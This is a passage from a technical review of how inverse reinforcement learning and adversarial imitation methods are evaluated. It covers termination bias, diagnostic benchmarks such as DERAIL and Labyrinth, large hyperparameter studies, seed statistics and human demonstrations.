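| Negative, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, with absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

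A perfect score on the Empty task is not evidence that a method learned from the expert, because an agent trained with only a constant penalty also gets a perfect score. On RedBlueDoors, an agent trained with the same penalty scores zero, so the 0.83 reached with the learned negative reward must come from the demonstrations. Few papers report a constant-reward baseline, though it requires no IRL and would make many published scores easier to interpret.

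### A learned reward for the time after the end

To remedy this, Kostrikov and colleagues stop treating the end as worth zero. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the classifier learns a reward for it as for any other. If that reward is r_abs per step, reaching the end adds γ·r_abs/(1 − γ) to the return from the episode's last step.

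If the classifier in the three-state world cannot tell expert from learner in the absorbing state, r_abs is also 0.693. With the other rewards unchanged, going straight to the goal now returns 1.78 + 0.99² × 69.3 = 69.7. One detour returns 2.44 + 0.99⁴ × 69.3 = 69.0, and looping for ever still returns 34.8, so the expert's route is best again. With an untrained classifier, every policy would have the same return of 69.3, so the sign of the reward would no longer favour any policy.

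Kostrikov and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly. With the positive form and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but it soon learned the tasks when the absorbing state was added.

The remedy's weakness is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so if most of the return comes from that state, how the agent got there matters little. On GoToDoor, the absorbing-state version in the table succeeded 26% of the time, about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might do better. They recommend AIRL's form of reward instead, which did best on all five tasks. But those tasks all have goals, and the early negative bias that Kostrikov and colleagues describe does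 most harm in tasks where the agent should survive, which these results don't cover.

Later methods have had the same fault. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, found that IQ-Learn did not treat absorbing states properly, and their corrected method did particularly well in environments that have them. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses a simpler fix for robot manipulation. It subtracts the largest possible reward so that the reward at every step is negative. This works when success is the only way to end an episode, but it builds in knowledge of the task that the demonstrations did not supply.

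### Episodes of fixed length

Even an unbiased method can exploit how episodes end. The developers of imitation, a software library of IRL and imitation methods, point out that a hand-chosen termination rule reveals information about the reward. In MountainCar, where an episode ends when a car reaches a hilltop, and CartPole, where it ends when a pole falls, a reward learner needs to find only the sign of the reward. Absorbing states let all methods use this information equally but do not remove it. By default, the library therefore stops with an error if someone trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of variable length. The developers allow exceptions where the termination rule is trivial and the task is hard, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

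The companion suite, seals, contains versions of standard benchmarks altered to remove such clues. In its robot running tasks, episodes continue after a fall until a fixed time limit. The learner's inputs also include the robot's position, so they contain everything needed to compute the built-in reward. For other environments, seals' *Utilities* include one wrapper that holds the agent in an absorbing state until time runs out and another that silently starts a new episode.

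Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) ran the methods in the *imitation* library on these robots with five seeds. GAIL's normalised return was 0.90 on Ant, 0.99 on Walker and 1.01 on Hopper. So although termination bias can inflate GAIL's scores, it does not explain GAIL's ability to imitate running robots.

### DERAIL

Freire and colleagues wanted each task to test one thing, to be as simple as possible, and to add to a broad set.

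| Task | What the agent must do | What the task isolates |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a sure route to a reward of 1, not a shortcut with an even chance of −100 | Handling of chance |
| EarlyTerm+, EarlyTerm− | Stay for ten steps at +1 each, or leave quickly at −1 each | Termination bias |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid, given its position and 20 random numbers | Ignoring irrelevant inputs |
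| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a randomly drawn curve for 20 steps | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a list of 50 numbers with the larger sum | Many inputs |
| InitShift | Choose between two outcomes in a branch the expert never entered | A new starting state |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a nearby goal from a random point on a large grid | Unseen states |
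| Sort | Order four numbers by swapping pairs | Learning a procedure |

Each method ran with 15 seeds and 500,000 steps, mostly at default settings, and received as many expert steps as it took itself.

The EarlyTerm tasks revealed differences between three implementations of GAIL. The versions in the *imitation* and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version in Justin Fu's code did the reverse. Whatever the demonstrations contained, an agent that always stays would produce the first pattern, and one that always leaves would produce the second. A paper that compares a new method with "GAIL" on Hopper could therefore have a strong or weak baseline depending on which implementation it used.

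AIRL's performance also varied between codebases. On Parabola, the *imitation* version came close to the expert, while Fu's version did worse than random. Termination bias cannot explain this gap because every Parabola episode has the same length, and these results don't show what caused it. On ProcGoal, Fu's version did better than the *imitation* version.

RiskyPath exposes an error in a model of behaviour rather than in code. The 2008 maximum-entropy method gives each whole path a probability that grows with its return, as if the expert could control the outcomes of random events. It did badly on this task, while a 2010 version that models one choice at a time did well. The two methods agree when the environment is deterministic, so a deterministic grid would not have distinguished them.

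A low score on InitShift is different because better IRL code would not fix it. The demonstrations contain no information about the branch where the learner starts. Methods whose reward depended on the action did worse than random because they learned to favour the one action the expert always took. Methods with state-only rewards did about as well as random. The only method that succeeded learned from comparisons between its own trajectories.

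That preference method also shows why 15 seeds are useful. On the EarlyTerm tasks, the code compared segments of equal length, which all have the same true reward, so the method learned nothing and kept its random initial reward. Some runs matched the expert by luck, and others did no better than random. With only two or three seeds, the method might have seemed to work.

### Labyrinth

DERAIL mostly tests whether a method works at all. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) ask whether the usual benchmarks can distinguish learning a task from memorising it. In MountainCar, they recorded one sequence of expert actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The average return was −104.9, above the −110 threshold for solving the task. In Hopper, they repeated the expert's action from the closest recorded state and got a return of 3,530, compared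 with the expert's 3,536.

Their alternative, Labyrinth, is a set of mazes that the agent sees in full, as images. The software identifies each maze's layout by a hash, a short code, and rejects repeats, so no test maze can appear in training. It also provides the best action in every position. Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six methods on shortest routes from the lower left to the upper right corner. The table shows the percentage of mazes that four of them solved. SQIL gives the expert's steps a fixed reward of 1 and the agent's own steps 0, and IUPE infers the expert's actions from observations.

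| Method | 3 × 3, training | 3 × 3, test | 4 × 4, training | 4 × 4, test | 5 × 5, training | 5 × 5, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53 | 66 | 34 | 37 | 37 | 2 |
| GAIL | 59 | 56 | 33 | 36 | 61 | 3 |
| SQIL | 31 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| IUPE | 56 | 63 | 50 | 68 | 75 | 5 |

In small mazes, the test routes often resemble the training routes, which helps explain why only SQIL shows a clear gap between training and test in mazes smaller than 5 × 5. In a 5 × 5 maze, GAIL scored 68% when only the start moved, but all six methods scored zero when both the start and the goal moved.

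Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that methods without IRL did better. The 5 × 5 test scores hardly support this, since cloning solved two of 100 mazes and GAIL solved three. Much of the failure also came from the training set-up. With ten times as much training, cloning solved every training maze and 34% of the test mazes, and 53% with a larger image network. Gavenski and Rodrigues did not report results for GAIL with the same changes, so it may be able to score far above 3%.

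Labyrinth also scores only policies, which are carried over unchanged to new mazes. It does not score recovered rewards, but the software can already compute routes, so someone could test a recovered reward by using it to plan in each test maze.

### From small tasks to large ones

Passing small tasks does not guarantee success on large ones. The *imitation* library's version of AIRL did particularly well across DERAIL, but in the library's later benchmark on robot tasks with fixed-length episodes, AIRL scored 0.09 on Ant and 0.28 on Walker. The comparison is not clean, because the developers had rewritten the code in between and the settings differed.

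One likely reason is the amount of data. The methods tested in DERAIL had 500,000 expert steps, whereas experiments on simulated robots typically supply one to ten trajectories. DERAIL's environments are also too small to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as a reward network that forgets early mistakes over thousands of updates. A suite can also test only for faults that someone has already suspected. Freire and colleagues drew on documented bugs and their own experience, and they included termination bias because Kostrikov and colleagues had found it two years earlier.

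A failure on a small task proves that the fault exists, but not how much it matters on other tasks. The bias that makes GAIL fail on EarlyTerm− helps it on Hopper, and it took a large tuning study to confirm that absorbing states matter across the standard robots.

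## Large tuning studies and repeated comparisons of methods

A published ranking compares methods at one choice of settings, often made by researchers who have just invented one of the methods. An adversarial method has dozens of settings, such as learning rates, network sizes and the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward. Several groups have varied these settings, or repeated a comparison in a new set-up, and found that rankings often change. They scored the trained policies, not the recovered rewards, so their results apply directly only to claims about imitation.

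### Varying more than 50 choices at once

For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) wrote one adversarial imitation program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents with it. Each of their ten tasks paired an environment with a kind of demonstrator. Eight tasks used demonstrations from trained experts, five with running robots and three with an Adroit hand (turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail). The other two used human demonstrations of the door and hammer tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept.

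Changing one choice while holding the rest fixed can mislead if the choices depend on each other, so Orsini and colleagues drew every setting independently at random for each agent. They first varied 57 settings across more than 120,000 agents. They then removed the clearly bad options and varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents. Most of their conclusions come from this second round. They scored each agent by its true return, averaged over ten evaluations spread through training, so a fast learner scores higher than a slow one that ends at the same level.

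#### The 95th-percentile analysis

Orsini and colleagues vary every setting at once. To compare PPO and SAC as the learning algorithm, for example, they take all the PPO runs, whatever their other settings, and find the score that only one run in 20 exceeds. They do the same for SAC and compare the two scores. The average over each algorithm's runs would be a poor summary, because it includes many random combinations that nobody would use, and the single best run would depend too much on luck.

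This roughly matches what a user could expect after a small search. The chance that 13 random configurations all fall below the 95th percentile is

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

so the best of 13 beats it about half the time. As a second check, Orsini and colleagues look at the top 5% of runs and count how often each option appears there. If a quarter of all runs use an option but half of the top runs do, the option is over-represented by a factor of two.

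The percentile depends on which values the researchers chose to sample. Suppose a method works well at one learning rate in 50 and fails at the others. Only 2% of its runs succeed, so its 95th percentile is a failing score, even though it would work very well for a user who knew the right learning rate. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis favours options that are not too sensitive to their settings. To address this for one group, they also compared the options at their best settings, and the order stayed the same.

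#### Details that outweighed the algorithm

Observation normalisation rescales each number in the robot's state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its effect was often much larger than that of the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, the choices that methods are usually named after. It could raise scores or lower them significantly. The scaling can be computed from the demonstrations or from the learner's own data, and the better choice depended on the robot. A paper that normalised inputs for its own method but not for a baseline could therefore report a large gap caused by the normalisation rather than by either method.

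The reward formula did matter when absorbing states were not used. The positive form, −log(1 − D), then did much better than the others on the tasks where falling or dropping the pen ends the episode, as termination bias would predict. Adding absorbing states removed that advantage, and AIRL's formula then did best in every task with a trained expert, though not with human demonstrators. PPO needed far more simulator steps than the three learning algorithms that reuse old data, which performed similarly to one another.

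Regularisers were the clearest example of settings that interact. A regulariser keeps the classifier from separating expert and learner so sharply that the policy gets little guidance. Spectral normalisation, which limits how fast the classifier's output can change, did best overall. Gradient penalty, which was designed for adversarial training, did only slightly worse, as did dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning.

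Training without a regulariser looked worse in this comparison, but much of the gap depended on the classifier's learning rate. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, between 100 and about 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. At that rate the classifier learns too slowly to become too sharp, which has much the same effect as a regulariser. Removing the regulariser without changing the learning rate would therefore make regularisation seem essential.

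An earlier study, which used a single configuration, had concluded that adversarial methods need a gradient penalty when they reuse old data. Orsini and colleagues tested four running robots from that study and got excellent results on them without any explicit regulariser. In a final comparison with 30 seeds, they chose the learning rate and the normalisation separately for each regulariser and task. Regularisers then made little or no difference on the four easier robots, but still helped on Humanoid and most of the hand tasks.

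The study's advice is less useful to someone who wants the recovered reward. Orsini and colleagues found that the action-probability term in AIRL's classifier significantly hurt performance, mainly because it works badly with SAC, and that AIRL's shaping term made little difference. They note that both terms are there to recover a transferable reward. A user who tuned AIRL for return would probably remove the action-probability term and choose SAC over PPO. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, rewards recovered with PPO transferred better.

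### Choosing settings without the true reward

Orsini and colleagues judged every configuration by its true return, as most researchers do. In real applications of IRL, the true reward is unavailable. If it were available, it would be simpler to train a policy on it without demonstrations. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) called judging configurations by true return a major flaw in how the field evaluates its methods and measured how much it inflates the scores.

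They studied behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to DAC, and primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL), which rewards the learner for staying close to the expert's states and actions without training a classifier. The nine environments were the five running robots and four Adroit tasks, all with trained experts. For each method and environment, they trained 100 random configurations with five seeds each, more than 10,000 agents in total. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom saw 25 configurations and picked one using a given measure. They scored the measure by the true return of the configuration picked.

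Four measures could stand in for the true return:

- **Action error** is the average squared difference between the learner's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
- **State distance** is the Wasserstein distance between the states the two visit, meaning the average distance one would have to move the learner's states to turn them into the expert's. If the expert runs at speeds of 3 and 5 and the learner at 3 and 4, the distance is 0.5.
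- **Unfamiliarity** uses a network that has learned to predict the outputs of a fixed random network on expert states. Its errors tend to be larger on states unlike those.
- **Learned return** is the total reward the policy earns under the method's own reward.

State distance did best for all three methods. Action error did worse because it tests the policy only in states the expert visited, so it misses small errors that later make the robot fall. State distance can detect these errors because measuring it requires running the policy. It also uses the same units in every run, so practitioners can compare different configurations.

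Learned return did badly, usually worse than action error. In an adversarial method, each run has its own reward, which keeps changing, and its scale often depends on the settings being compared. For example, a GAIL policy that imitates perfectly should earn 0.693 per step with the positive form of the reward, or 693 over 1,000 steps. A poor policy that exploits a weakness in a slow classifier might get D = 0.8 at every step and earn 1,609 over the same 1,000 steps, so a practitioner who picked the higher learned return would choose the poor policy.

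#### How much the scores fell

On Adroit, all three methods scored far lower with settings chosen using a stand-in measure than with settings chosen using the true return. Hussenot and colleagues plot this gap without printing the values, but they conclude that the usual practice of tuning on the true return can significantly overestimate how well a method would work without a known reward. Even so, when state distance was used to choose both the method and its settings, the resulting policies earned about as much reward as the demonstrator on both the running robots and Adroit.

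Another option is to tune on a task whose reward is known and reuse the settings on the target task. Hussenot and colleagues include a table of normalised returns for settings chosen on the target task itself and for settings chosen on Hopper.

| Task | Settings chosen on | Cloning | Adversarial | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ant | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Ant | Hopper | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
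| Humanoid | Humanoid | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Humanoid | Hopper | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Adroit door | Adroit door | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Adroit door | Hopper | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

On Ant and Humanoid, the adversarial method beats cloning when each has settings chosen for the task, but loses badly when both use settings chosen on Hopper. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how they are tuned. Hopper is an extreme case, however, and settings chosen on Adroit's relocate task, where the hand moves an object to a target, gave the adversarial method a score of 0.98 on the door task. Settings transferred better when they were chosen on several tasks, but choosing them by state distance on the task itself still worked better on average.

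A measure can also favour a method that optimises it. Choosing between the three methods by action error gave results similar to those of cloning, even where another method was better, probably because cloning minimises action error directly. PWIL minimises something close to state distance, so state distance could in principle favour PWIL, but choosing by state distance gave results about as good as those of the best method.

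Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran a larger search using Wasserstein distance, a close relative of state distance. A language model wrote new formulas for turning the classifier's output into a reward, and the search kept those whose trained policies had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the demonstrations. The researchers used the true return only to report normalised scores over 16 seeds.

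Hussenot and colleagues tested these measures with skilled demonstrators in environments where the learner sees the full state, and left flawed demonstrations and camera images for later work. With a flawed demonstrator, a small state distance may mean only that the learner has copied the mistakes. State distance also reflects how well a policy imitates, so GAIL's constant reward would get a perfect score.

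### One comparison, two opposite recommendations

Kai Arulkumaran and Dan Ogawa Lillrank have published two versions of their comparison, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, with nearly opposite advice. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. Their best performer was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which rewards a step for resembling the expert's steps and can also penalise it for resembling the learner's own. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) found that GAIL, an adversarial method, "consistently performs well", and could not get GMMIL to work.

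Both versions gave every method the same number of tuning trials, but almost everything else changed:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | SAC |
| Demonstrations | From a half-trained agent, every 20th step | From an expert, 5, 10 or 25 complete trajectories |
| Absorbing states | No | Yes |
| GAIL's options | AIRL's reward formula and one gradient penalty | Several reward formulas, regularisers and loss functions |
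| Tuning trials per method | 20 for each robot | 30 for each amount of data, with one result for all four robots |
| Final runs | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |

The next table gives the true returns. The two simulators use different scales, so only comparisons within a version are meaningful.

| Version | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
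| 2021 | GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| 2021 | Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| 2021 | PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| 2023, 5 trajectories | GAIL | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| 2023, 5 trajectories | GMMIL | 575 | 300 | 820 | 60 |
| 2023, 5 trajectories | Cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| 2023, 25 trajectories | GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| 2023, 25 trajectories | GMMIL | −8 | 620 | 855 | 13 |
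| 2023, 25 trajectories | Cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |

The later version does not show that the earlier one was wrong, because no experiment changed one thing at a time. The learning algorithm is the most likely cause of GMMIL's collapse. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank also adapted two other methods designed for algorithms like PPO, and those mostly failed with SAC too, despite extra tuning and regularisation. They suspect a fundamental problem with moving these methods to an algorithm that reuses old data. The 2023 version also changed GMMIL itself, using a random sample of expert steps for each update because comparing each step with the whole expert dataset would have taken too long.

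GAIL had an advantage over GMMIL even though both had 30 trials. Its list of options drew heavily on the results of Orsini and colleagues, whose search covered half a million agents, while GMMIL had no similar study to draw on. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank acknowledge this when they call GAIL's success unsurprising. Their finding is still useful to someone choosing a method today, because that person can use the same earlier work. It is weaker evidence that adversarial training is a better idea than matching moments.

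The learning algorithm also limited what the 2021 version could measure. On Walker2d, PPO scored 536 when trained on the true reward, about half of the demonstrator's 1,107. Three methods scored between 519 and 591 on this task, which may reflect PPO's limit more than the quality of their rewards.

Some of the 2023 scores look like accidents of tuning. AdRIL, a simpler method that gives fixed rewards to expert steps and penalties to the learner's old ones, scored 1,192 on Ant with five trajectories, 116 with ten and 5,246 with 25. More data should not cause a tenfold drop like the one between five and ten trajectories. AdRIL has one setting that can ruin the policy if chosen badly. Settings were searched separately for each amount of data, and each search had to find a compromise for four robots. A test with only ten trajectories would have made AdRIL look like a failure on Ant, even though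 it performed about as well as GAIL with 25.

Both searches used the true return to choose settings, so the objection of Hussenot and colleagues applies to them too. The methods that failed in 2023 are further evidence against using the learned return instead, because the rewards they assigned to the learner rose during training, as they would in a successful run, while the policies stayed poor.

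Behavioral cloning did fairly well in both versions when it had enough data. With 25 complete trajectories, its return was 85% of GAIL's on Ant, 94% on Hopper and 98% on Walker2d, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. Unlike GAIL, it learned without using the simulator.

### Seeds and intervals

Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can end very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed enough to look like results from different algorithms. IRL papers still usually use five seeds per method.

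The 2021 results above show what this means for a ranking. On HalfCheetah, cloning beat GMMIL by 283, but the standard deviations over five seeds were 186 and 546. The standard error of the difference is

√(186² + 546²) / √5 ≈ 258

so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. GMMIL's lead over cloning on Hopper, by contrast, is about six standard errors. The same table therefore contains both solid and doubtful differences, and their sizes alone do not show which is which.

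Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages. Researchers often compute an interval with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of runs from the actual runs, with repeats allowed, recalculate the summary score, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. When the runs come from several tasks, they draw separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight.

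They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0.05, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 1.00. The ordinary mean is 0.84 because of one failed run. The interquartile mean is 0.94, and would be the same if the failed run had scored 0.85. It is therefore a steadier measure for comparing methods, but it leaves out the failure, which would matter to anyone who can do only one run. The optimality gap, the average shortfall from the expert's score of 1, includes the failed run and is 0.16 here.

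Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of a method's score, but that score is still misleading if the method is poorly tuned. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compared how much scores varied between tuning settings and between seeds, for 731 pairings of a method and a dataset in offline reinforcement learning and imitation. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairings, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

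### What shared code does and does not fix

A common codebase removes one cause of conflicting results, since two implementations of GAIL can each fail on tasks where the other succeeds. The *imitation* library of Gleave and colleagues offers three IRL algorithms, three imitation algorithms and one that learns from preferences, all built on the same reinforcement learning code, and its automated tests cover 98% of the code. If two papers use the same version of the library, a difference between their GAIL scores is unlikely to come from a bug in one paper's implementation. Sharing code matters because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes, small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges at all.

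The *imitation* library leaves the settings to its users. *GRAIL* (2026), which uses imitation learning to recognise an agent's goal, takes cloning, GAIL and AIRL from this library. For GAIL, it lists three settings with three candidate values each, or 27 combinations at most, and keeps the values with the best and most consistent results. Publishing the candidate values lets readers see how limited the search was, but they still can't tell whether a wider search would have changed the ranking of the methods.

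*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) leaves AIRL out of its main table because AIRL performed poorly despite extensive tuning. But in experiments by Sapora and colleagues, which used far more demonstrations and a different simulator, AIRL matched a policy trained on the true reward on Humanoid. Omitting AIRL avoids reporting an unfair score, but it leaves readers without the evidence they would need to work out what went wrong.

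*JumpStart* directly tests whether shared code is enough. In an earlier project that wrote clean, comparable versions of several offline methods, cloning often ranked near the bottom. After 200 tuning trials per method and dataset, cloning ranked near the middle on continuous control tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the datasets also differ. In a closer test on 49 shared datasets, the method IQL ranked above BCQ after tuning, but not with the original code at its published settings.

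### Recent studies of the benchmarks themselves

Which method ranks first can also depend on the choice of tasks. *JumpStart* drew thousands of random subsets from its 57 continuous-control datasets and recorded which method came first in each. With subsets of ten datasets, a method other than the overall winner came first 25% of the time on both of the study's summary scores. With 20 datasets, this still happened 15% of the time. The study did not include adversarial or IRL methods, so its percentages may not apply to them, but IRL papers typically test on four or five similar robots, which is weaker evidence for a ranking than ten datasets.

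It also found that a search can stop too early for a fair comparison. On continuous tasks, most of the gain in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of methods took longer to settle. A researcher who stops when scores level off may therefore have a good policy from each method but an unreliable ranking.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks for robot arms. Most policies in that field learn by imitation and recover no reward, but the audit's methods also apply to IRL papers. One of the benchmarks, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026 alone. Using only the published averages, Jiang and colleagues found that 19.8% of the record scores claimed on LIBERO were provably better than the previous record, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin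 2.0.

The averages are often not enough because they leave out which attempts succeeded. Suppose two policies face the same 100 starting positions of one task, and the old one succeeds 90 times and the new one 94. If the new policy succeeds wherever the old one did and four times more, the test that Jiang and colleagues use gives

Z = 4 / √(100/99 × (4 − 4²/100)) = 2.03

which passes the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645. But the new policy might instead win ten positions and lose six. The 4 inside the bracket, which counts the positions where the results differ, then becomes 16, and Z falls to 1.00. Both cases produce the same published scores. A claim that is not provable in this way may still be true, and publishing the result of each attempt would settle it.

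The audit also checked whether high scores required the abilities the benchmark was meant to test. On LIBERO, where the robot should follow written instructions, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that could not read and instead received a code for each task. It scored 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four parts of the benchmark, where the records were 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%. Hopper has the same kind of problem, since an agent trained with a constant reward earns a third of the expert's return.

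On CALVIN, where a robot carries out chains of five tasks, the official test always places the blocks in the same poses. When Jiang and colleagues drew new poses from the range used in training, the score of the best of the three policies they tested fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. When they instead redrew the order of the tasks by the official procedure, scores changed by at most 0.11. The policies had therefore adapted to a narrow kind of test rather than to the exact test cases. The same check would be worth running on the simulated robots used in IRL, because their starting poses also vary little.

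### Checks that would make a comparison credible

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tuning as part of the method and recommends giving every method a comparable opportunity to do well, though not necessarily identical settings. A paper should at least state the range of values searched and the number of trials for each method. If one method has had years of public tuning and another has had none, the paper should report this, and a larger search for the newer method may be fairer than an equal one.

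The reported score should not come from the runs used to choose the settings. Suppose the expert scores 1.00, every setting of two methods has a true average of 0.80, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. A researcher tries 25 settings of the first method and five of the second, once each, and reports the best run of each method. On average, the reported scores will be about 1.00 and 0.92, so the first method will wrongly seem to match the expert and outperform the second. Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes this error. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank did this with ten seeds in 2023.

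Choosing settings by a measure that a real user could compute, such as state distance, gives a more realistic score. A paper can report this score next to the one for settings chosen by true return. Users could then see from a large gap that the method works only with information they will not have.

The baselines should include cloning on complete trajectories, a constant reward, and the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward can reveal a weak learning algorithm, as it did for PPO on Walker2d in the 2021 comparison. Researchers should also finalize the list of tasks before they see results, and publish the return of every episode, along with the failed runs, so that others can calculate intervals and run paired tests.

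To support a claim about the recovered reward, the search should also select settings by how well new policies perform after training on the frozen reward. This is the most demanding change. With 25 settings, five IRL runs per setting and five retrainings per reward, it requires 625 retrainings for each method and task. Screening settings by in-loop score first would save most of this computation, but it could discard the settings that produce the best rewards. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the settings with the best in-loop scores produced the worst rewards.

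## Human demonstrators compared with trained ones

Almost all the experiments described so far used a trained policy or a planner as the expert, but most proposed uses of IRL involve people, who behave differently. A few studies have run the same methods on both kinds of demonstration, and others have simulated human biases to measure their effect on the recovered reward. Their results give good reason to doubt that a ranking of methods based on trained experts will hold for people.

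### What is different about human data

A trained policy applies one rule to the current state, but a person opening a door with a simulated hand may stop to think first. Orsini and colleagues point out that the recording then contains many examples of doing nothing in that state and few of the useful movement. A learner that always took the most common action would never move. Recordings from several people vary even more, because people differ in skill and in how they do the task.

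People's actions may also depend on more than the current state. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) list the control device, the person's earlier actions and the history of the episode as possible influences. The standard IRL model leaves these out because its policies depend only on the current state.

Human demonstrations may also differ from the experiment in length and aim. In D4RL's human data for the Adroit door and hammer tasks, the operators decided when they had finished, whereas the learner must act for exactly 200 steps. Some operators may have stopped just before the door was fully open, although the built-in reward is highest when it is. Some hammer recordings have such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect the operator failed. They still consider the built-in reward a reasonable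 score for policies. It is a worse standard for recovered rewards, because a reward that captured these operators' goals would differ from the built-in one.

Sometimes no available policy can copy the person. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but cannot insert it as a person would, because it has no sense of touch. For one imitation algorithm they prove that, with high probability,

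V(expert) − V(learner) ≤ 3/(1 − γ) · min ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ + sampling error

The minimum is over the policies the learner can express, and d is how often a policy takes each action in each state. More demonstrations shrink the sampling error but not the first term. The usual experiments never test that term, because they use a trained expert with the same body and inputs as the learner, which makes it close to zero.

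### The door and hammer experiments

On the door and hammer tasks in the tuning study by Orsini and colleagues, the best settings for the classifier and the reward depended on who supplied the demonstrations:

| Choice | Trained expert | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Input to the classifier | States and actions | States only |
| Width of the classifier network | Mattered little, unless very small | Narrower networks did better |
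| Regularisation | Helped | Helped more |

The classifier also needed a lower learning rate with human data. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a classifier overfits more easily to the quirks of human demonstrations than to those of a trained policy. For example, a large network could learn to recognise one operator's pauses and give a lower reward to any learner that lacks them, even if it opens the door well.

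They suspect that ignoring actions helps because of the difference in length. A learner that has to fit a movement into 200 steps must often perform it faster or slower than the person did, so it can pass through the same states but needs different actions.

They also offer an explanation for the change of reward formula. With a perfect classifier, each formula makes the policy minimise a different measure of how far its visits to states are from the expert's. AIRL's formula minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖E), which is infinite if the learner ever visits a state that the expert never does. The positive form minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

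JS(π, E) = ½ KL(π‖M) + ½ KL(E‖M)

where M is the average of the two distributions. This never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693.

Suppose a person opens the door in 150 steps, and the learner copies the movement at the same pace and then has 50 steps left over. The learner spends a quarter of its time in states that the recording does not contain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.096, about 14% of its maximum. The positive form of the reward gives the extra steps 0, whereas AIRL's form gives them a penalty that grows without limit as the classifier becomes more certain. If an exact match is impossible, a bounded penalty lets the learner accept a small mismatch to do the rest of the task well.

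This account is plausible but untested, since no experiment varied only the length of the recordings. Termination bias often explains the success of the positive form, but it cannot do so here because the learner cannot end an episode early or prolong it.

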